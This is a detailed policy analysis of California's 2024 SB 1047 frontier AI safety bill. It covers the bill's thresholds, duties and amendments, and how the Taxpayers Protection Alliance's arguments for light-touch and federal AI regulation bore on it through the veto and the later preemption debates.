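# The Taxpayers Protection Alliance and California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill

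## What SB 1047 would have required, and who the Taxpayers Protection Alliance is

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (TPA) is an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that campaigns for low taxes, restrained public spending and light regulation. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. TPA sided with the bill's critics but wrote far more about AI regulation in general than about the bill.

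Legislators amended the bill ten times, and several of the best-known objections to it apply only to earlier versions, so this section starts with the final text.

### The models and harms in question

Companies train an AI model by running data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are useful. The amount of computing used in training is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and SB 1047 used it to decide who had duties under the bill. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was one whose training took both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at average cloud prices. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models then available had used about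 a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

The bill would also have applied to some developers who fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further on new data, usually to specialise it. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the same duties. Anyone who spent less would have had none of those duties. The $10 million threshold mattered most to people who work with open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

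Starting in 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the bill's computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. If the cost of training a model at the 10^26 level had fallen below the dollar threshold, the law would no longer have covered such models unless the legislature amended it.

The duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly:

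- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. It did not cover biased hiring software, everyday deepfakes or lost jobs.

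### What a developer would have had to do

Before training a model, SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would apply and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The company then had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

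It also needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its own control. A company that had released its weights to the public did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model. It had to report safety incidents, such as theft of the model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours. From 1 January 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

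Under the bill, a developer could release a model without official approval, but had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was therefore right to reject critics' claim that the bill created a licensing regime. However, the developer had to judge for itself what counted as an unreasonable risk, and could lose a lawsuit if a court disagreed.

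SB 1047 would have protected employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and to warnings about models too small to be otherwise covered by the bill. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

Beyond its rules for developers, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. It defined a large cluster as one that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to train a covered model in about twelve days at full capacity. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups, to be housed at the University of California if possible. These plans were more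 limited than the bill's publicity suggested. A 14-member consortium would have drafted a proposal for the cluster by 2026, and even that depended on a later budget appropriation.

The attorney general would have been the main enforcer, with the power to sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. Developers would have faced the penalties only where a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

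SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, meaning where Congress had displaced state law on the same subject. This clause is relevant to the later argument about who should regulate AI.

### What the amendments changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March text, describes a rather different bill. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. A developer that could was exempt from most other duties but had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The March text had no cost threshold, and it covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Senator Scott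 Wiener's office had assured startups, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that the bill created no new obligations for them, but the March text could have covered an unusually efficient model from a small company.

By June the drafters had added the $100 million condition and renamed the exemption the "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a developer now had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model was safe. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a company could not know what a model was capable of without training it, but could not claim the exemption unless it knew beforehand. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the exemption confusing, and removed it.

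That change gave every developer of a covered model the full set of duties, so it was hardly a concession to industry. The same round of amendments required outside audits, starting in 2028 under that version of the bill, and let the Frontier Model Division adjust the computing thresholds. It also limited the shutdown duty to copies within the developer's control, which addressed a long-standing complaint from the open-model community.

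The original developer would have remained responsible for modified copies of its model until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made the model a covered one in the first place. The committee acknowledged that it had not solved the problem this created, since a model's behaviour can begin to change after a tiny amount of fine-tuning. It cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples are enough, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for the original training of GPT-4. The committee doubted whether any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications.

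Most of the real concessions came in August. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three outside groups that sponsored the bill (the others were Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice). His list of the changes, Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, is a supporter's account, but the final text bears it out on the main points:

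- **Perjury.** The criminal penalty went. Certifications became "statements of compliance", subject to the ordinary law on false documents.
- **The regulator.** The Frontier Model Division disappeared. Its main remaining tasks passed to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
- **The standard of care.** "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. A court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done, and could compare the company's protocol with those of its competitors.
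- **Penalties.** Civil penalties no longer applied to violations that neither caused harm nor created an imminent risk of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The $10 million floor entered the bill.

The fine-tuning change left an ambiguity in the final text, which lists fine-tuned copies among a covered model's "derivatives" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition could exclude copies modified for less, though this was probably not the intention. Calvin explained that an original developer would be liable for what a bad actor did with a modified model if the original had materially enabled the harm. That condition limited the liability of companies that release open models but did not eliminate it.

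Whether an objection to SB 1047 was accurate therefore depends on when it was made. Complaints about perjury or a new AI agency were accurate in July but out of date by the time the Assembly voted, while the complaint about liability for other people's modifications still had some merit in September.

### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative tracking page, gives these votes:

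| Date (2024) | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
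| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |

Opposition grew even as the bill became milder. A single senator voted no in May and nine did in August.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists the ayes and noes by name. Other published counts differ. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 for Bloomberg the same day. The Bloomberg figure may be an early tally, since 41 is a bare majority of the 80-seat house. Some members crossed party lines, with Democrats such as Jacqui Irwin and Evan Low voting no and the Republicans Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron voting aye. Wiener's office also misstated the last Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's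 Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

### The Taxpayers Protection Alliance

David Williams founded TPA in 2011 and is its president. He came from Citizens Against Government Waste, an older Washington group best known for its catalogues of wasteful federal spending, and TPA has kept much of that character. It attacks public subsidies for sports stadiums, city-owned broadband networks, defence programmes that run over budget and the finances of the Postal Service. It also campaigns against taxes and restrictions on vaping. Dan Savickas and David McGarry wrote much of its work on technology around the time of the bill. (In California, "TPA" in 2024 often meant the Taxpayer Protection Act, a proposed ballot measure on state and local taxes that had nothing to do with the group.)

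TPA is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the federal tax code, which allows it to lobby without a fixed limit. Its sister organisation, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, is a 501(c)(3) charity, which can offer donors a tax deduction but may do only limited lobbying. Neither has to name its donors publicly. Their annual tax returns show how much money they received and how they spent it, but a particular gift usually becomes public only when the giver is itself a non-profit that lists its grants. TPA's filings therefore do not show whether any AI developer or technology investor was paying for its work in 2024.

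TPA wants what it calls light-touch regulation of AI, which would apply existing law to proven harms and require no prior approval for development. Wiener also used "light touch" to describe SB 1047, meaning that it covered very few companies and wrote into law the safety commitments that the largest of them had already made.

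## What TPA argued while the bill was before the legislature

TPA wrote about AI regulation throughout the year before the veto, but apparently never about SB 1047. Searches under the names of Williams, Savickas, McGarry and another TPA writer, Juan Londoño, found no statement, column or letter on the bill from that period. TPA did make a general argument against regulating AI development, mostly directed at the federal government, and much of it applies to SB 1047.

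### From the Biden order to the veto

President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. TPA's executive director, Patrick Hedger, responded that Congress should itself legislate on AI, with an approach "based in facts, not fear". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023) published his comments on 3 November with a list of questions about the order. The list contains most of the arguments TPA used over the following year.

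TPA started from the economist Thomas Sowell's view that every policy is a tradeoff, so supporters of a rule must show that its benefits exceed its costs. AI companies were already running their own safety tests. TPA expected that turning these into formal reviews under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would slow innovation and favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. It also objected to the executive order's demand that developers of the riskiest models notify the government and share their test results. TPA argued that officials had previously stretched "national security" and "public health" to justify metal tariffs on allies and the cancellation of student loans. It added that agencies already had powers that applied to AI, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power over consumer fraud.

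This is as close as TPA came to addressing the substance of SB 1047. Encode Justice, one of its sponsors, told the Assembly that the bill covered the same models that Biden's order focused on.

On 10 January 2024, four weeks before Wiener introduced the bill, TPA released "Getting Smart About AI", a policy guide written for Congress rather than the California legislature. In TPA's announcement, *TPA Releases Policy Brief Regarding Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), Williams called for an incremental approach. He wanted Congress to examine how existing powers could apply to AI before it gave new ones to "bureaucrats".

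In May 2024 TPA joined 13 other groups and one individual in signing *A Pro-Innovation Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a letter from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, to the U.S. House of Representatives' task force on AI. The signatories asked lawmakers to use existing law first and to make targeted changes only where it proved insufficient. They preferred NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk to rules that apply before any harm occurs, especially rules that come with a new agency. They wrote that innovation should be "innocent until proven guilty" and warned that heavy regulation could let China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates take the lead. They did not mention SB 1047, which had already cleared two state Senate committees and, as then written, would have created a new state office for AI.

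McGarry came closer in June, in Blaze Media's *The right approach to AI policy* (2024). He praised House Majority Leader Steve Scalise for opposing new AI regulation, and argued that much of the pressure to regulate came from fear of harms that would probably never happen. He cited Calvin Coolidge's remark that of ten troubles coming down the road, nine will end up in the ditch. He accepted, however, that even libertarians favour filling "gaps in the laws" where necessary. He complained that state lawmakers were considering hundreds of AI bills, but singled out Colorado's for criticism, which Governor Jared Polis had signed in May while listing its flaws.

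TPA's other AI campaign that summer concerned political advertising. Williams (2024), in *Profile in Courage and Regulating AI Generated Political Speech*, a newsletter of 28 June, opposed a federal plan to require disclosure when a campaign advertisement used AI. TPA argued that regulators should deal with deceptive advertisements whatever tools produced them, and that they would struggle to define AI because the term can cover anything from a spellchecker to a supercomputer. The newsletter also listed TPA's output for the week, which included articles on Pennsylvania's cellphone tax and Colorado's broadband fees but nothing on SB 1047. The bill had passed an Assembly committee ten days earlier and faced another in four days. In September, when the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, McGarry (2024), in *TPA Submits Comments to FCC on Proposed AI Disclosure*, was still making the case about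 political advertising.

### Who signed the letters against SB 1047

Two coalition letters against the bill came from TPA's part of the political world, and TPA signed neither.

The International Center for Law & Economics published the first, which ALEC Action (2024) dated to 14 June. Ten people signed it. Nine represented eight organisations: the Abundance Institute (two signatories), ALEC Action, the American Consumer Institute, the Center for Data Innovation, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Digital First Project, the International Center for Law & Economics and the R Street Institute. The tenth was Vance Ginn, a former chief economist at the White House budget office.

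The second letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), went to the governor on 27 August, the day before the Assembly vote. Its eight signatories were the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, R Street, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) lists the same eight.

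TPA is also missing from the official list of opponents. On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named 19 organisations that opposed the bill and two more that would oppose it unless it was amended further. The list was broad enough to include the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance. TPA could have registered its opposition later, since BillSponsor's legislative tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*, lists further analyses in July and August.

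It is unclear why TPA did not sign the June letter. Three of its partners on the May letter (R Street, the American Consumer Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute) signed it, as did the sister organisation of a fourth, the American Legislative Exchange Council. The June letter included an argument one might expect from a taxpayers' group, though TPA seems not to have made it. The signatories wrote that California had a budget deficit and depended heavily on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few AI startups to other states could hurt its finances.

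### Could existing law have done the job?

TPA's preference for existing law makes good sense for fraud, the example in the May letter, because that law still applies when the fraud is committed with AI. Fraud is common and leaves identifiable victims, and a successful prosecution discourages others from committing it.

SB 1047 dealt with disasters that might happen only once. After a biological weapons attack, prosecutors could charge the attacker, and victims could sue a developer whose negligence had contributed. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company some reason to be careful, but no company can pay out more than it has, and a lawsuit cannot undo mass casualties. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. Wiener told the committee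 that the past decade had shown what happens when new technologies grow unchecked before anyone evaluates their risks.

By McGarry's own standard, the law arguably had a gap. He could still reply that it was not worth filling because the harms were so unlikely. The groups that wrote to Newsom in August went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. They quoted a study that found no existential threat from language models because such models cannot learn new skills independently. That finding concerns models acting on their own, so it has little bearing on a person using a model to help build a weapon, the first harm on the bill's list.

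Coolidge's remark has a different weakness because it considers the number of troubles but not their severity. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500 million loss, the bill's minimum for a cyberattack without mass casualties, has an expected cost of $5 million. If compliance cost less than that and removed most of the risk, it would be worthwhile on financial grounds alone. If the chance were one in a million, the expected cost would be $500 and the bill would look absurd. TPA's own test of benefits against costs calls for an estimate like this, but TPA gave none and simply treated the probability as very low.

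TPA's objection to prior approval applies only partly to SB 1047. The bill would not have required developers to get permission to train or release a model, but it would have imposed duties on them before anything went wrong, and the May signatories opposed such duties. The committee replied that the duties broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. TPA had acknowledged in 2023 that companies were testing their own models, so the dispute was over whether the law should require them to do so.

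Supporters argued that competition made voluntary testing unreliable. The committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that companies could not be left to "grade their own homework", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The bill would have reduced self-grading less than Bengio's phrase implies, because developers would still have written their own protocols and judged their own risks, although an outside auditor would have checked whether they complied with the law.

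The August amendments moved the bill towards TPA's position by limiting penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expressed dismay at them in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, quoting a summary by the ethicist Carissa Véliz, who complained that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. She slightly overstated the change, since the attorney general could still sue over an imminent threat to public safety. But a company that skipped its tests without causing harm or imminent danger would probably have faced no penalty, which is close to the rule that innovation is innocent until proven guilty.

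TPA also complained about terms that could be stretched, such as "national security." That complaint applied less to SB 1047, which defined most of its harms by mass casualties or a dollar amount, though the final category, "other grave harms," left some room for interpretation. TPA's distrust of giving agencies new powers applied more directly, because the bill would have let state officials revise the computing thresholds every year.

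### Who would have paid for compliance?

TPA warned in 2023 that formal safety reviews protect large companies from small ones. Hedger also argued, in a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, that AI could help small firms compete with the technology giants if government left it alone.

This objection largely fails because of the $100 million threshold. A startup training a smaller model would have had no duties as a developer, and neither would one that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's large model. The compliance costs would have fallen on the companies TPA expected to benefit. The argument is stronger for a challenger training its first model above the threshold, because it would have had to set up a compliance programme for that one model, while established rivals could spread the cost over several.

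It is hard to say how much that would have cost. The August signatories called the costs "burdensome" and the Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous", but neither gave a figure. Cloud computing companies would also have borne some of the expense, since they would have had to check the identity of their largest customers, and they could have passed the cost on. CalCompute was meant to give startups something in return, but the August signatories fairly called what remained of it a feasibility study.

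Many startup founders worried more about going to prison than about the paperwork. In June the technology industry's allies argued that developers could go to jail if someone misused their software, because the bill required them to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener rejected this in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024): "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison." He was right that misuse by a customer was not perjury, which requires a deliberately false statement by the person certifying. But at the time the bill still included the criminal penalty for false certification.

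The sponsors also disputed that safety rules would drive the industry away. In the column *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Gandhi (2024), a vice president of Encode Justice, wrote that it was wrong to treat the bill as a choice between innovation and regulation, or as a decision on whether AI development would stay in California. Nathan Calvin, speaking for another sponsor, said that the bill would promote both safety and innovation, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Both the sponsors' claims and the opponents' warnings that the industry would leave were predictions.

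### Open models

None of TPA's statements and columns described above mentions open models. The best-known objection to SB 1047 on this subject belongs to its allies.

The June signatories conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but they called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" because its liability rules were incompatible with how programmers share open software. A company cannot control what strangers do with model weights it has published, so it might keep them private if the law held it responsible for the results. As training runs grew, the law would cover more of the best models. The signatories added that AI safety could suffer because researchers rely on open models to study it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", as Fortune (2024) reported.

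Part of this fear concerned the shutdown requirement, which some developers had read as requiring an off switch in every copy of a model. The Assembly committee amended the clause in June to exempt copies outside the developer's control and to let companies put the shutdown mechanism in their hardware rather than in the model.

Modified copies were a harder problem. In August the opponents quoted eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control" what users did with their products. The final bill required only reasonable care from developers, and it shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough.

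Even so, the bill would have been harder on open models than on closed ones. After a company publishes its weights, it can't monitor users, block the dangerous ones or fix a safeguard that fails, as it could if it had kept the weights private, and a stranger may be able to remove the safeguards for little money. The company would therefore have had to consider before release how dangerous the model would be without them. If the model would then pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the company could not have published the weights, while a competitor might have been able to sell controlled access to an equally capable model. Supporters would say the law should work this way.

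That falls well short of a phase-out, which would have happened only if most models above the threshold were that dangerous. The committee did not assume they were. It considered it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might be completely harmless, in which case officials could raise the computing threshold. The phrase "near today's frontier" was also misleading, because the bill targeted models well beyond those of June 2024.

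### The $100 million line

The June signatories also objected to the cost threshold. They wrote that computing gets cheaper quickly, so one company could train a model above the threshold and face regulation "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a similar model six months later and face none.

They gave no figures, but some invented ones make the point clearer. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations when that much computing costs $105 million at average cloud prices. The model exceeds both thresholds, so the company has to comply. Prices then fall by a third, and a rival repeats the same training for $70 million. Its model exceeds the computing threshold but not the cost threshold, so SB 1047 does not apply, even though the two models may be equally capable and dangerous.

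Six months is too short for this example, since prices would have to halve about every ten months. But the first model is just over the threshold, so a 5 percent fall in prices would exempt an identical successor. A model that cost $200 million would not face this kind of competition until prices had halved.

The rival could not have escaped the bill just by negotiating a discount, because the bill used average market prices at the start of training rather than what a company paid. The August signatories objected that no one could reliably determine such an average when large customers negotiate their own terms. That was a reasonable concern for a company close to the threshold, although the wording the Assembly committee proposed in June let developers use their own reasonable estimate.

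"In perpetuity" was an exaggeration. The duties applied to a particular model, and under the June text the annual certifications would have ended once the developer withdrew the model and the copies it controlled. Once prices fell, the first company could also have trained its next model of the same size without any duties under the bill.

The example shows that cost is a poor measure of danger, and that the first company to reach a given size would have faced a burden that later ones avoided. It does not show that the bill would have burdened small companies, because falling prices would have exempted more of them every year. Falling prices also weaken the same signatories' argument about open models. If computing became cheaper as quickly as they expected, developers would soon have been able to publish models of that size without coming under the bill.

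Removing the cost threshold would have treated the two companies in the example equally, but only by regulating both, which the signatories opposed.

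## The veto, and TPA's campaign for a single federal standard

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 at the urging of an unusual mix of critics. They included Google, the open-source group Mozilla and eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, had written to him that a state AI bill had "very little public safety benefit". Some of Newsom's reasons overlapped with TPA's arguments, but he rejected the group's view that government should wait for proven harm.

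### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began by criticising the bill's thresholds. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This was a reasonable objection, since the bill would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. The obvious remedy was to cover smaller models too, but TPA probably would not have welcomed that, since it had complained for a year that AI rules burden small companies.

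Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how people use AI. He said it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. That last phrase is misleading, because the duties fell on whoever trained the model. A shop that used the finished model to answer customers' questions would have had none.

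Newsom and TPA agreed on the principle. In March 2025, Williams, Savickas and colleagues wrote in *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, submitted to the federal government, that policymakers should regulate AI's outputs, not the technology itself. They compared a general AI law to a single law for every product that contains steel.

But regulating uses can mean different things. Newsom's list of concerns resembles Colorado's 2024 law, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), requires developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. TPA opposes that law, and in January 2026 Londoño testified against a Washington state bill that he thought repeated its mistakes, according to *TPA Testifies Against Proposed AI Regulation in Washington State* (2026). TPA wants officials to apply existing law to harmful outputs, whereas a governor worried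 about high-risk uses may well write new rules for each.

Some opponents of SB 1047 saw this danger at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and writes the newsletter thezvi, quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball's warning that California already made would-be government contractors document all their uses of generative AI. Ball feared that Western governments were drifting towards requiring the same of everyone.

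Newsom's third reason was a lack of evidence. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, presumably a study of how their capabilities are developing, and rules that could keep pace with the technology. TPA also asks for regulation based on facts, but by facts it means harms that have already occurred. A trajectory analysis is a forecast meant to let governments act earlier. Newsom said "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the right approach.

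Newsom also disagreed with TPA about who should act. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. TPA could welcome the bill's defeat, but Newsom committed in his veto message to regulating AI in some other way.

### Was the explanation sincere?

Wiener thought the veto message contradicted itself. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, summarised Newsom's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can cover too few models and too many uses of them. Wiener's complaint that the governor's office had not offered this advice while legislators could still change the bill was stronger. He also called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and warned that developers still faced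 no binding restrictions from American policymakers because Congress was paralysed.

Other supporters did not believe Newsom. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted, wrote that lobbyists had pressed for the veto and that Newsom would have rejected a more comprehensive bill too. Mowshowitz added that it was strange for Newsom to object that the bill left out small companies when he had earlier worried about its "chilling effect" on them. Neither offered direct evidence of Newsom's motives, but the law he signed a year later gives their suspicion some support.

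### TPA's account of the vetoed bill

Searches found no TPA statement on the veto. The closest is McGarry's Townhall column of 20 November 2024, *Schumer's Misguided Plan to Hand AI Regulation to the Administrative State*, which concerns Congress and does not mention SB 1047. McGarry attacked the AI Safety Institute, which Newsom had just praised, as a possible way for officials to make law without congressional oversight. He argued that voluntary standards tend to become requirements. He also criticised a plan for a national computing resource for AI researchers. He accepted that it could help small developers, but expected special interests or political factions to control its standards. He did not discuss CalCompute, which would have been a similar facility at state level.

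TPA mentioned the bill, without naming it, in its March 2025 comments. It wrote that California and Colorado had "passed comprehensive AI bills of their own" and noted in brackets that California's governor had vetoed its bill. The footnote cites a law firm's article that calls Colorado's law "comprehensive", an R Street commentary and a radio news report on SB 1047.

The word suits Colorado's law much better than California's. In an article on later California legislation, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state bills, distinguished broad consumer-protection laws like Colorado's from bills aimed at the companies that build the models. Colorado's law applies to employers and lenders that use high-risk systems. SB 1047 would have covered a handful of developers and a short list of catastrophes, and Newsom's main complaint was that it was not comprehensive enough. One could defend TPA's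 word because the few companies covered would have had many duties, or because the bill applied to a model whatever people used it for. But the comments do not mention that California's bill left out almost everything Colorado regulated.

In the same comments, TPA makes its best argument against the design of bills like SB 1047, quoting Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who wants regulators to "regulate performance, not process". In credit scoring, for example, he thinks a regulator should require lenders to check that their models assess risk accurately for all groups, but should not dictate what data they train on. SB 1047 relied heavily on process, including written protocols and audits. However, Castro's method works for lending because lenders make thousands of loans and can count the mistakes, and nobody can measure a model's record on mass-casualty attacks that way.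 The nearest equivalent is to test before release whether the model could help with such an attack, which the bill would have required.

TPA also warned that leading AI companies were lobbying for regulation because they could bear its costs better than new competitors could. This fits SB 1047 badly, whether or not it is true elsewhere, because Google was among those asking for the veto.

### The argument against state AI laws

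TPA accepts that states usually make good "laboratories for democracy", where governments can try different policies and compare the results. In its March 2025 comments, TPA argued that this does not work for digital services. A company may be in one state, its servers in a second and its customers everywhere. Customers can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to make their connection appear to come from somewhere else, so the company may be unable to tell which state's rules apply.

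That is a real difficulty for laws that protect one state's residents, such as privacy laws, but much less of one for a bill like SB 1047, because a developer's duties would have been the same wherever its users lived.

Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) contains a version of the argument that applies better to SB 1047. The letter, which is dated 28 January 2026 and which Williams signed, warned that a few states could set "de facto national standards" and so undermine democratic accountability. No developer would train one frontier model for California and another for the rest of the country, so SB 1047 would probably have changed how companies built models used by people in Ohio, who had no vote in California.

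Having every company follow California's rule is a different problem from a patchwork, and the two complaints are in tension because each company would then have one rule to follow. A patchwork arises when several states regulate the same developers, and it is costly when their requirements conflict or each state requires its own paperwork. If one state is only stricter than the others, a company can often satisfy them all by meeting the strictest standard.

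### The $112 billion figure

TPA used privacy law as an example of what a patchwork costs, writing that studies estimate the state privacy patchwork "has cost the American economy up to $112 billion per year". Its footnote cites one report, *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published in January 2022.

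The figure is a projection. The foundation estimated that if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, those laws would cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion. Only California, Virginia and Colorado had passed comprehensive privacy laws when the report appeared. By September 2024, "more than a dozen" states had done so, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the fifty-state patchwork still did not exist when TPA wrote that it had cost this much.

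Even an accurate figure for privacy laws would be a poor guide to SB 1047, because those laws can apply to any sizeable business that keeps customer data, while the bill applied only to the few that train the largest models. The comparison works better for Colorado's law, which affects businesses in many industries. TPA's general point still holds, since complying with many different laws does cost more than complying with one, but no measured cost supports it.

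### The case for states acting first

Supporters of state laws do not generally claim that a patchwork is desirable. A bipartisan group of California legislators conceded this in a letter to Congress, which the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan published as *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The legislators supported targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI, but argued that states should keep experimenting in the meantime and give Congress models to copy.

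They wrote in May 2025, when the House was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July, 99 to 1. When the idea returned that autumn, 36 state attorneys general urged Congress to reject it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

The case for state regulation depends on how long Congress takes to act. Kohler and Klaus (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment soon after the veto, observed that California's legislature had passed a bipartisan bill on the safety of advanced AI, which Congress had failed to do. In its March 2025 comments, TPA noted that Congress had passed no major AI legislation, called it "very early" for comprehensive regulation, and advised regulators to let the technology mature. Following all of TPA's advice at that point would have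 left frontier models without state or federal rules.

The January 2026 letter explicitly asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily, before writing a national framework, and said that existing laws and federal agencies would still apply. Those would leave a good deal of protection against fraud or discrimination, but mainly the threat of a lawsuit afterwards for the disasters SB 1047 addressed. The letter does not name the state laws it would suspend or say how long the preemption would last.

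A bare ban on state laws also faces a legal difficulty. The California legislators cited *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision on sports betting, for the rule that Congress cannot order states to refrain from legislating. Congress can still displace state law by regulating companies itself, so a federal standard would be legally safer than a bare ban.
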